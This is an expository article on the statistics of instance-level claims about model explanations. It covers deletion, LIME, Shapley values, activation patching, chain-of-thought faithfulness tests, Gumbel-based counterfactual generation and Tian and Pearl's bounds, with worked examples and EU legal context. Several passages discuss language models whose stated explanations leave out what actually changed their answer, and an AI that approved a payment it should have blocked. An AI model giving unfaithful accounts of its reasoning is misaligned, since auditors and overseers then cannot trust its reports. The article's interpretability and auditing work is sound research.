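# Can instance-level claims about model explanations be statistically justified?

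## What a claim about a single output says, and who needs one

An explanation method is a procedure for working out why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Modern models compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why a model rejected a loan application, for example. Many explanation methods therefore rely on experiments. An analyst deliberately changes something in the input or inside the model, which is called an intervention, then runs the model again and checks whether the output changes. The result is usually a claim that the changed part was, or was not, responsible for the original output.

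Suppose a sentiment model labels film reviews as positive or negative. It labels "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive, and someone says that the word "gorgeous" was responsible. This is an instance-level claim because it concerns one output on one input. The claim that adjectives drive the model's predictions on average is a population-level claim, and it could be true even if "gorgeous" had no effect in this review. A word's effect in one sentence can differ from its usual effect. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) scored single words by erasing them. "Wonderful" usually marks praise, but it scored −0.76 in a negative review whose writer thought the film's star might be alone in having a wonderful time, meaning that erasing the word made the correct label more likely.

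Methods also disagree about cases like this one. *ICE* (2026), which statistically tests explanations of language models, includes cases where a gradient method (one that scores each word by how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in it) picked out "a" instead of adjectives such as "gorgeous". That explanation is a claim about what influenced the model's output, though most people would reject it because of what "gorgeous" means to them.

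### How the methods work

The simplest experiment is to delete words. Suppose that the model, given the word "movie" plus some of the three adjectives, returns these made-up probabilities:

| Adjectives kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| gorgeous | 0.90 |
| witty | 0.85 |
| seductive | 0.70 |
| gorgeous, witty | 0.96 |
| gorgeous, seductive | 0.93 |
| witty, seductive | 0.90 |
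| all three | 0.97 |

Deleting "gorgeous" from the full review lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.90, and the label stays positive. But "gorgeous" on its own raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, more than either of the other adjectives does. Two popular methods combine such numbers into an attribution, a score for how much each word contributed.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model near a single input with a simple model, typically a linear one, that uses a readable representation of the input, such as which words are present (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022, *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*). The analyst makes many copies of the review with random words missing, records the complicated model's output for each, and fits a linear model in which each word's coefficient is its score. Copies closer to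 the original get more weight, and the analyst chooses how much more. If all eight rows of the table count equally, "gorgeous" scores 0.20. If the weighting is so steep that only the full review and its three one-word deletions count, it scores 0.07.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Start with "movie", add the adjectives one at a time, and note how much the probability rises when "gorgeous" arrives. The rise depends on what is already there: 0.40 if "gorgeous" comes first, only 0.07 if it comes last. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, of which there are six here, and for "gorgeous" it is 0.213. In symbols, with *d* words in the set *N* and *v*(*S*) for the output when only the words in *S* are present:

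$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

"Witty" gets 0.173 and "seductive" 0.083, and the three scores add up, apart from rounding, to the 0.47 difference between the full review and the word "movie" alone. Scores from SHAP, the best-known family of tools built on this idea, add up in the same way. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that the choice of the function *v* is often the most consequential one in the calculation, because it requires deciding what it means for a word to be absent.

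Other interventions change the model's internal computations. A network processes its input through a series of layers, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. In activation patching, the analyst runs the model on a second input, such as "dreadful, witty, seductive movie", and saves the activations at one place. The analyst then runs the model on the original review, copies the saved activations into the same place, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If the label turns negative, the patched component carried information that mattered to this output.

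The analyst can also set an internal quantity to zero, or increase or decrease it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this with features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that converts activations into a short list of active features and then back again. This conversion alone disturbs the model a little, so the paper compares the edited run with one that also uses the autoencoder but leaves the features unedited. Any difference between the two runs is then due to the edit.

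Language models that write out their reasoning before answering allow a third type of experiment. An analyst can delete a step from this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, or replace it with a false one, and let the model finish. An unchanged answer suggests that the answer did not depend on the step as it appeared to. A similar experiment tests the explanations that models give for their answers. In the version used by *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), another language model inserts an adjective before a random noun, or an adverb before a random verb, 20 times for each example. If an insertion changes the answer and the new explanation leaves out the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

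Whether an edit "changes the answer" depends on how change is measured. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) measures the effect of an insertion in two ways, as the distance between the model's probabilities before and after, and as a yes or no for whether the top answer changed. By those measures, deleting "gorgeous" shifts the probabilities by 0.07 and leaves the top answer the same. A verdict, meaning an instance-level claim reduced to yes or no, always involves a cut-off of this kind, even if it is unstated.

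### Turning the claim into a quantity

The person who blames "gorgeous" wants the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the model. Dasgupta and colleagues distinguish this from the demand that an explanation make sense to a human user. "Gorgeous" makes more sense to people than "a" does, but that is not evidence that it is more faithful.

"Accurately reflects the model" is still too loose to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within that tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs like the altered ones, a condition that plain word deletion can easily break. With a tolerance of 0.05, the Shapley value of 0.213 fails to predict the effect of deleting "gorgeous"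 from the full review, since the true drop is 0.07. The same value is exactly right as the average effect of adding the word across all orders, so a claim that the score is faithful is incomplete unless it names the intervention.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who study the insides of models should adopt statisticians' vocabulary for this. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. "The fall in the probability of 'positive' when 'gorgeous' is deleted from this review" is an estimand, and so is the word's Shapley value. "How much 'gorgeous' mattered" is not yet exact enough to be one. An estimator is the procedure that approximates the estimand from a limited number of runs. With three adjectives, eight runs cover every combination, so no approximation is necessary. A review with 100 removable words has about 10³⁰ combinations,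 so an analyst samples some of them and the result is an estimate.

An estimand is identifiable if unlimited evidence of the available kind would determine its value. Suppose an auditor cannot run the sentiment model and has only a log of its past inputs and labels, in which "gorgeous" and "witty" always appear together. A model that responds only to "gorgeous" and a model that responds only to "witty" would produce identical logs, so the effect of "gorgeous" is not identifiable from the log, however long it grows. An auditor who can delete words and rerun the model can tell the two apart almost immediately.

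### Three ways a verdict can fail

The auditor with the log shows one way to go wrong, which is to make a claim that no amount of the available kind of data could settle. The remedy is a different kind of access, an extra assumption or a weaker claim. Medical researchers always face a version of this, called the fundamental problem of causal inference, because nobody can observe one patient both taking and not taking a drug.

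Noise is a separate problem, and more runs do fix it. Suppose an analyst estimates the Shapley values above from ten randomly chosen orders instead of averaging over all six exactly. The true value for "gorgeous" is 0.04 higher than for "witty", but the gap ranges from −0.28 to +0.36 across orders, so its standard error over ten orders is about 0.08. Roughly one analyst in three would report that "witty" mattered more. Reducing the standard error to half the true gap takes around 180 orders. The question itself is sound here, and an analyst who had checked the spread would have known that ten orders were too few to rank the words.

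The easiest error to miss is an accurate answer to a different question. Suppose somebody computes the Shapley value of "gorgeous", correctly finds it the largest of the three, and reports that the review would not have come out positive without the word. The review would still have been positive, at 0.90. More sampling would not expose this error, because the Shapley value is correct and the mistake is in how it was interpreted. Joshi and colleagues describe a broader form of the mistake. They distinguish "does changing A change B?", which experiments over many prompts can answer, from "for this input, would changing A have changed B?", and they hold that evidence for the first question does not justify an answer to the second. Even if an experiment shows that adjectives matter in 90% of reviews, this review could be among the other 10%.

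Researchers can avoid some of this by saying what they computed. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they ask researchers to publish those assumptions along with the scores. That helps readers who know how to use them, but many of the people who most need a verdict on a single case don't know how.

### Who needs a verdict on one case

A person refused a loan has little use for the fact that income drives the lender's model on average. European law gives such people some rights to an explanation of their own case. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person may then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of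 the system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, university admission, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 86 covers every use on the list except critical infrastructure.

On the European Commission's reading, nobody can make effective use of this right before December 2027. The Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, and the amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the wording of Article 86 unchanged. But it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list. While the amendment was still a proposal, the Commission told member states, in slides included in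 the General Secretariat of the Council's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk. Systems already on the market by December 2027 mostly fall outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

An older right, under the General Data Protection Regulation, is already in use. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court. According to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer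 the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

That last suggestion comes close to naming an instance-level estimand, which is whether the refusal stands when this applicant's data are changed. A Shapley value does not measure this, for the same reason that the largest score in the film review did not show that the label depended on "gorgeous". Article 86 is vaguer. "Main elements of the decision" could mean the data the system received, the items with the highest attributions, or the items whose change would have reversed the outcome, and these three lists can differ. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants the explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively. The items that would have reversed the outcome are the most useful for that purpose, since they show an applicant which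 error in the file is worth disputing.

Auditors also need verdicts on single cases, and other people must be able to reproduce them. Mahale (2026) writes in *Explanation Multiplicity* that an audit means that two auditors reach the same conclusion. An auditor may have only one reasoning trace, perhaps from an AI system that approved a payment it should have blocked, and must say whether the stated reason for approval was the one that led to it. Published tests of written reasoning mostly report rates. Suppose that 1,000 insertions of the kind described above change the model's answer 200 times, and that the new explanation omits the inserted word in 30 of those cases. The model's unfaithfulness rate is 15%, which excludes the 800 insertions that changed nothing. The auditor learns something about the model from this rate but very little about the trace. Even the verdicts on individual examples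 concern explanations the model wrote for altered inputs, while the auditor needs a verdict on the explanation for the original input. Researchers have since built FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of reasoning traces with human labels, to check verdicts on individual traces.

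## What can be known from rerunning the model on one input

Somebody who says that "gorgeous" made the film review come out positive is comparing what happened with something that did not happen, namely the model's output for the same review without the word. Statisticians describe such comparisons with potential outcomes. Take a single unit *u*, such as a patient or a film review. Write *Y*₁(*u*) for the outcome if the unit gets a treatment and *Y*₀(*u*) for the outcome if it gets the alternative, or control. The effect of the treatment on this unit is

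$$Y_1(u)-Y_0(u)$$

*Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live four more years with the standard treatment but only one with a new surgery. Compared with the standard treatment, the surgery would shorten her life by three years. Her doctors cannot discover this, because they will see only one of the two outcomes. Holland (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

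Holland described two ways around the problem. The statistical one estimates an average effect instead of the effect on Joyce, by randomly assigning treatments within a large group and comparing the results. But if a surgery adds three years to the lives of half the patients and takes three years from the other half, its average effect is zero. Holland warned that such an average, however carefully estimated, may be irrelevant to the one unit of interest.

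Holland's other solution, the scientific one, assumes that the unit stays the same. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the light come on believes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This belief assumes that the room's response to an untouched switch does not depend on when somebody looks, and that having been dark a moment ago does not change how the room responds now. If the light had been flickering by itself, the belief would be unjustified. These assumptions rarely hold for patients, who age, recover and react to earlier treatments.

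### When the effect can be computed exactly

Brady Neal, in *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*, replies to Holland that the problem does not arise inside a computer program, because an experimenter can run the program, change one setting and run it again with everything else the same. In one of Neal's examples, the unit is a neural network and the treatment is its learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments the network makes in training. The experimenter trains the network once with each of two learning rates and subtracts one test error from the other. For this to work, the unit has to include everything that stays constant between the runs, and Neal explicitly includes the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices).

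A trained model behaves this way because its learned numbers do not change from run to run and it does not remember earlier runs. A single pass of an input through the layers, called a forward pass, is deterministic, so the same input gives the same probabilities. The fall of 0.07 after deleting "gorgeous" is therefore exact and needs no error bar or assumption about other reviews. The same is true if the analyst changes an activation instead of a word. The one practical risk is that a company may update its model between the two runs, which would break the first of Holland's assumptions.

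The fundamental problem of causal inference does not prevent instance-level claims about models, as long as each claim is about a specific edit and a specific computed quantity, though most people who want a verdict on an explanation want to know more than that.

### The same review with worse food

A restaurant owner may ask how the model would have rated a review if the food had been worse. Food quality is a concept, and changing it in a text requires choosing words. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the *CEBaB* dataset for such questions. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 real restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit had been different and everything else the same. The result was 15,089 texts covering food, service, ambiance and noise.

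One of their simplified illustrations is the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which has a rating of four stars out of five. Changing "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" lowers the rating to two, and leaving out the lobster lowers it to three. "Without the good food" could mean either change, so the effect of the good food could be two stars or one. Holland made the general point that a cause has an effect only relative to a specific alternative.

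Even after the owner settles on bad food, many wordings remain. Suppose a model predicts 4.0 stars for the original. It predicts 2.1 if the lobster is "terrible", 2.8 if it is "bland" and 1.4 if it "made us ill". The effect of the food is then −1.9, −1.2 or −2.6 stars, and each of these numbers is exact for its own edit. Abraham and colleagues define the individual causal concept effect as an average over such texts:

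$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid do(C=c',\,U=u)\bigr]-f(x_u)$$

Here *f* is the model's output, *x*ᵤ is the original review, and *u* stands for the circumstances of this diner's visit. The term *do* means setting the concept *C* to a new value *c*′ while keeping the circumstances the same. The average is over all the reviews that might have resulted. If the three wordings above were the only possibilities and equally likely, the effect would be −1.9.

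This average is still an instance-level quantity, since it concerns one visit and one original review. But it can't be computed by rerunning the model, because it depends on what the diner would have written after a worse meal. The diner had only one meal, so the fundamental problem applies again, to the diner rather than the model. Abraham and colleagues call the average a theoretical quantity and in practice use the difference between the original and a single rewritten text. That difference is exact for the one rewrite, but it estimates the concept's effect from a sample of one.

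Abraham and colleagues then used these differences to check several methods that estimate the effects of concepts. Most of the methods could not beat a simple baseline that skips the rewriting and uses another diner's review that has the required ratings, as if the two diners were interchangeable. An analyst who has no rewritten text to compare with should therefore be cautious about any method's estimate for a single review.

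### Sampled answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a routine called the sampler draws one at random. An analyst can compute exactly how an edit changes the probabilities at a given step, but the answer a user saw also depended on the random draws, and usually nobody kept the random numbers.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a model that gives its favourite colour as blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. When an analyst replaces "blue" with "purple" and lets the model continue, the text ends with thanks to the user for asking. It ends the same way if the analyst leaves "blue" in place and reruns the model from that point. The new ending came from fresh random numbers, and the edit may not have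 affected it.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and some prompts include a hint pointing to A. Over many runs, the model answers A 70% of the time with the hint and 40% of the time without it. The hint therefore raises the rate by 30 percentage points, which is a population-level fact about runs of this question. Now take one logged run in which the prompt included the hint and the model answered A. The instance-level question is whether the model would have answered A in that run without the hint.

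Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study how likely it is that someone who was exposed to a risk and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. This form of the question comes up in lawsuits and epidemiology, and they call the answer the probability of necessity. In the example, it is the probability that the model would not have answered A without the hint, given that it answered A with the hint.

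Each run can be modeled as starting with a draw of random numbers that determines the model's answer both with and without the hint. The logged run used one of the 70% of draws that give A with the hint. Some of these are also among the 40% that give A without the hint, and for those the hint was unnecessary. The two rates do not determine the exact size of this overlap. It is at most 40% of all draws, and at least 10% because 70% and 40% add up to 110%.

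| Answer that the draw leads to | Largest overlap | Unrelated answers | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with or without the hint | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| A only with the hint | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| A only without the hint | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| B with or without the hint | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Each column reproduces the 70% and the 40%. The last row divides the second row by 0.70, since the logged run is known to have given A with the hint. If *p*₁ is the rate with the hint and *p*₀ the rate without it, the bounds are:

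$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1}\;\le\;\text{probability of necessity}\;\le\;\frac{\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

The formula assumes that whatever put the hint in the prompt did not also influence the random draw, which is a safe assumption here. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions. A million extra runs would make the estimates of the two rates more precise, but the probability could still be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.86.

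That range includes one half, so an auditor cannot say whether the hint was more likely than not to have been necessary. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held an exposure responsible if it more than doubles the risk, which puts the lower bound above one half, but the hint multiplies the rate of A by only 1.75. If the model still answered A in 70% of runs with the hint but in fewer than 35% without it, the hint would probably have been necessary. If it answered A in more than 65% of runs without the hint, the hint would probably not have been necessary. When either rate is 0% or 100%, the two bounds are equal and the probability is known exactly. This is true of any model that always gives its most probable answer, so the problem did not arise with the sentiment model's labels.

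Partial knowledge of how the cause acts can also narrow Tian and Pearl's bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete maps of which variables affect which others to rule out some of the ways the draws could divide.

### Keeping the random numbers

The easiest experiment is to remove the hint and run the model again. The new run uses new random numbers, so it gives B with probability 0.60 whatever happened in the logged run. Taking 0.60 as the probability of necessity assumes the "unrelated answers" column of the table, in which a draw's answer with the hint carries no information about its answer without the hint. More reruns only bring the estimate closer to 0.60. A single rerun is much less reliable, since two auditors who each did one would reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time, and even reruns that keep the hint give B 30% of the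 time.

Alternatively, the analyst can keep the original random numbers and change only the text. Chatzi and colleagues do this by saving the state of the random number generator at every step and restoring it at the same step of the new run. Reusing the random seed is not enough in the colour example, because the original run had already used some of its random numbers on the words before "blue", and a new run that begins after the edited word would start again from the first number.

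They must also specify how the random numbers select a token, and they use the Gumbel-max trick to do this. The sampler takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, and selects the token with the highest total. Over many draws, this selects each token with its correct probability. With the original random numbers, the model that was forced to output "purple" continued that purple is the colour of lavender, which closely follows the original sentence about the sea.

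In the hint example, only the difference between the two Gumbel numbers matters. With the hint, A's log probability is 0.85 higher than B's, because the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is 0.85. The model therefore picks A unless B's Gumbel number exceeds A's by more than 0.85. Without the hint, B's log probability is 0.41 higher, so the model picks A only if A's Gumbel number exceeds B's by more than 0.41. All noise that gives A without the hint also gives A with it. The overlap is therefore as large as possible, and the probability of necessity is 0.43.

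An analyst can sometimes estimate what an altered model would have written in place of an existing text, even if nobody saved the noise from the original run. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw noise at random from the values that would have produced the existing text, then run the altered model with that noise. Repeating this gives a range of texts the altered model might have written, with a probability for each. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recorded noise to generate alternative versions of students' writing.

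### Why data cannot choose between 0.60 and 0.43

Both numbers come from procedures that match the observed rates perfectly. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a small example to show why no amount of such data can distinguish between procedures like these. Their paper is about medical decisions, but the example applies to any random choice. Four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, which an intervention changes to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Suppose the second outcome occurred without the intervention, and we want to know which outcome would have occurred with it.

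Suppose the sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each outcome and as long as that outcome's probability. It then picks a random point and returns the outcome whose stretch contains it. The sampler returned the second outcome, which had the stretch from 0.25 to 0.50, so the point was in that stretch. After the intervention, the third outcome occupies exactly that stretch, so the same point would return the third outcome. But if the programmer had listed the fourth outcome before the third, the fourth would cover the stretch, and the same point would return the fourth. The order of the list doesn't affect the probabilities, with or without the intervention, so no one could discover it by observing outcomes.

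The first of these answers is odd because the intervention made the third outcome less likely and left the probability of the second unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that excludes it. Under this condition, the observed outcome can change to another only if the other's probability grew by a larger factor than its own. With Gumbel noise, which satisfies the condition, the outcome in the example remains the second with a probability of 77% and otherwise changes to the fourth.

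Oberst and Sontag prove that with only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, the assumption that the hint never turns an A into a B. Tian and Pearl had already shown that under monotonicity the probability of necessity equals the lower bound. So when there are two answers, 0.43 follows from counterfactual stability alone, without assuming Gumbel noise.

The arguments for the stability condition rest on what seems natural. Ravfogel and colleagues add a precedent from psychology, a 1927 model by Louis Thurstone in which people choose the option with the highest score after random noise is added to each score. They show that if a language model's sampler works this way and there are more than two options, its noise must follow the Gumbel distribution. They acknowledge that other mechanisms satisfy the condition and can give different answers. They also report that Chatzi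 and colleagues found Gumbel noise produced texts closer to the originals than a ruler-like sampler did. This closeness isn't evidence that the model would have written those texts, though it is attractive in a comparison.

With a language model, an auditor may have better evidence than rates, because the sampler is software that someone can inspect. If the system that produced the logged answer used Gumbel noise, and its operator saved the generator's states, then rerunning it from those states without the hint is the kind of experiment Neal describes and needs no assumption about naturalness. The same holds for a ruler-like sampler, although the result might then depend on the arbitrary order in which a programmer listed the tokens. Such a result would be correct about the system but would reveal very little about what the model had learned. An auditor who has only the two rates can justify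 a range of 0.43 to 0.86, and anyone who reports a single number should name the sampler it depends on.

The figure of 0.43 also holds only if the answer is a single draw. If the model writes out its reasoning first, removing the hint can change an early word, and all later words then follow a different text. A run that gives A without the hint could therefore give B with it, even if the noise at every step stays the same. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and Chatzi and colleagues note that this can break the stability condition even for a single token.

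Ravfogel and colleagues found that a small edit to a language model can change text it wasn't meant to affect. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris and ran the edited model with noise inferred from those sentences. The museum was in Rome in 54.6% of the new sentences and still in Paris in the rest. Other details also changed, including the century of the museum's founding in one case. The edit also altered continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences by about 10 to 15%, measured by how many changes it takes to turn one text into the other.

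### When removing one part changes nothing

The sentiment model has no random draws, but a correct result from it can still mislead. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. An experimenter who removes one rock at a time would see the bottle break each time and conclude that neither rock broke it.

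The adjectives in the film review behave similarly. Deleting any one or two of "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" leaves the label positive. The three single deletions lower the probability by 0.07, 0.04 and 0.01, a total of 0.12, but deleting all three words together lowers it by 0.47, to 0.50, which favors neither label. The label therefore did not depend on any single adjective, but it did depend on the three together.

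The remedy is to remove parts in combination, but the number of model runs this requires grows quickly. A review of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words and 161,700 groups of three. Mueller recommends an addition that requires fewer runs, inserting a part where it was absent as well as removing it where it was present. Adding "gorgeous" to the bare word "movie" raises the probability by 0.40, although deleting it from the full review barely changes the probability.

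Language models contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Researchers have found that some heads act as backups and start to matter only after another head is disabled. Removing heads one at a time misses a backup, because it does nothing while the first head works. This method can also make the first head look less important than it is, because the backup takes over part of its job.

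It is less clear how often this affects real verdicts. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated components of a large language model that were fully redundant at the same moment, like the two rocks. More often, causes in a network add up, and each has a small effect that an analyst can measure. But analysts often discard small effects that fall below a cut-off, which brings the problem back. With a cut-off of 0.10, all three adjectives would count as irrelevant.

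If deleting a reasoning step changes the model's answer, the answer depended on whether the step was there. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence, because the model may not have used the step, or it may have gotten the same information from another sentence.

### Effects and mechanisms

A changed output does not show how the edited part had its effect. A program could store the eight probabilities from the film review example in a table and look up the right one. It would respond to every possible deletion exactly as the sentiment model does, so no deletion experiment on this review could tell the two apart, although they would behave very differently on other reviews. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. What an analyst can learn about a mechanism depends on which experiments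 are available. Even when experiments test components inside the model, several different sets of components can pass the same test.

Joining separately measured effects into a chain does not solve this. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a hint might change a step in a model's reasoning, and that step might affect the answer, yet removing the hint might leave the answer unchanged. Mueller expects such broken chains to be common in neural networks, except where all the influence must pass through a single bottleneck. Testing whether the hint affected the answer therefore requires removing the hint and checking the answer itself.

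However, an analyst who looks only at effects on the final output can miss how the model got there. Mueller studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. Earlier researchers had found an internal feature that promotes the next number, but their diagram of the relevant components showed nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on this feature's activity instead of the final output. The new diagram included earlier features that respond to particular numbers and later ones that respond to increasing sequences.

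### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to a model that sometimes refuses harmful requests. The lowest level is association, which concerns whether certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses. The middle level is intervention, which concerns whether changing those activations changes how often it refuses. The top level is the counterfactual, which concerns what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with. The researchers warn that experiments over many prompts do not settle a single case, which is an instance of the general rule that evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the level above.

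On this view, almost every verdict about a single output is a claim on the top rung. Joshi and colleagues call such claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", yet their list of what a top-rung result would justify includes the statement "For this forward pass, the intervention would have caused refusal."

The two positions are compatible because Joshi and colleagues define a counterfactual claim as one about the same prompt under an *unobserved* intervention. If an analyst reruns the prompt with changed activations and records the new probabilities, the intervention has been observed. Because the forward pass is deterministic, the second run shows what the first would have produced with the change. Claims remain unverifiable if they concern interventions that nobody carried out or could carry out, such as giving the diner a worse meal, or removing a hint from a past run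 whose random numbers are gone. Joshi and colleagues also limit the permitted statement to the one prompt, so it does not imply that the same change would work on others.

A forward pass produces only probabilities for the next token, so whether a change would have caused a refusal also depends on the random draw. Suppose the model had a 10% chance of beginning its reply with a refusal, it complied, and the change raises that chance to 95%. The probability that the change would have turned this reply into a refusal is what Tian and Pearl call the probability of sufficiency, and they give bounds for it. The lower bound is the increase in the probability of refusal divided by the original probability of compliance, 0.85/0.90, or 0.94, and the upper bound is 1. An analyst can therefore say that the change would almost certainly have made the model begin with a refusal, without knowing anything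 about the sampler. If the change had raised the probability only to 60%, the bounds would be 0.56 and 0.67, and "would have caused refusal" would be too strong.

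## Choosing what replaces the removed part

Rerunning a model gives the exact effect of a specific edit, but "remove the word 'gorgeous'" does not yet specify one. The analyst must also decide what goes in the word's place, and this decision is the replacement rule. Under five common rules, the sentiment model might return these made-up probabilities for the film review, which it originally scored at 0.97:

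| What replaces "gorgeous" | Example of the result | Probability of "positive" | Effect of "gorgeous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | witty, seductive movie | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| a neutral placeholder | (blank), witty, seductive movie | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| words drawn from all reviews | tedious, witty, seductive movie | 0.82 on average | 0.15 |
| words that fit the rest of this review | charming, witty, seductive movie | 0.96 on average | 0.01 |
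| unemotional words from other reviews | Thursday, witty, seductive movie | 0.89 on average | 0.08 |

The effects differ because each rule defines a different estimand, not because anyone made a mistake. The last three rows involve random draws, which add some sampling noise, but with unlimited draws the effects would still be 0.15, 0.01 and 0.08. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, which provides confidence intervals for experiments on models' internals, writes every reported quantity as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. A claim about one review fixes the input but must still state the intervention.

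*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features (the separate items in an input, such as words or an applicant's income). Three choices determine each method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it condenses the results into scores. The choices are independent, so an analyst can keep the Shapley formula for computing scores, change only what replaces the removed features, and get different scores for the same prediction.

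The choice of replacement can determine whether a feature matters at all. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network to predict a sum of four terms, one of which was an untransformed variable with an average of 2. That variable contributes 2 to a typical prediction when compared with zero, but nothing when compared with its own average.

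### What each rule asks

Deleting the part shows what the model would have returned for a shorter text. Deletion is easy to carry out and explain, but it can change the text's meaning as well as remove information. For example, deleting "not" from "not good" reverses the opinion.

Replacing the removed part with a neutral value tests what the model does when the position exists but is empty. This works only if the value is neutral to the model. A lender's model will probably treat an income of zero as poverty, not as missing information.

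Drawing the replacement from the whole dataset compares "gorgeous" with whatever other reviews contain, and ignores the rest of this review. Drawing words that fit the remaining text measures what "gorgeous" adds to what the other words already suggest. Since "witty" and "seductive" suggest praise, most of the substitutes are also words of praise, and the effect almost disappears. Using text from other examples, with words that would reveal the label filtered out, shows what happens when ordinary but irrelevant material fills the space. Analysts who work inside a model face the same choice, because they can set an activation to zero, add noise to it or copy in a value from another run.

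### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

Researchers have argued longest about the choice between drawing from the data at large, which gives interventional Shapley values, and drawing conditionally on the remaining features, which gives conditional ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example with two yes-or-no features. Suppose that they are whether a loan applicant has a job and whether the applicant receives a salary. Half of all applicants have both and half have neither. The model returns 1 for applicants with a job and 0 for the rest, and it ignores the salary entry. For an applicant who has both, the average outputs are:

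| Features kept | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| job | 1 | 1 |
| salary | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. If the analyst keeps the salary and draws the job from all applicants, the result is 1 half the time. If the analyst draws the job only from applicants with a salary, the result is always 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives interventional Shapley values of 0.5 for the job and 0 for the salary. The conditional values are 0.25 each, so the salary gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

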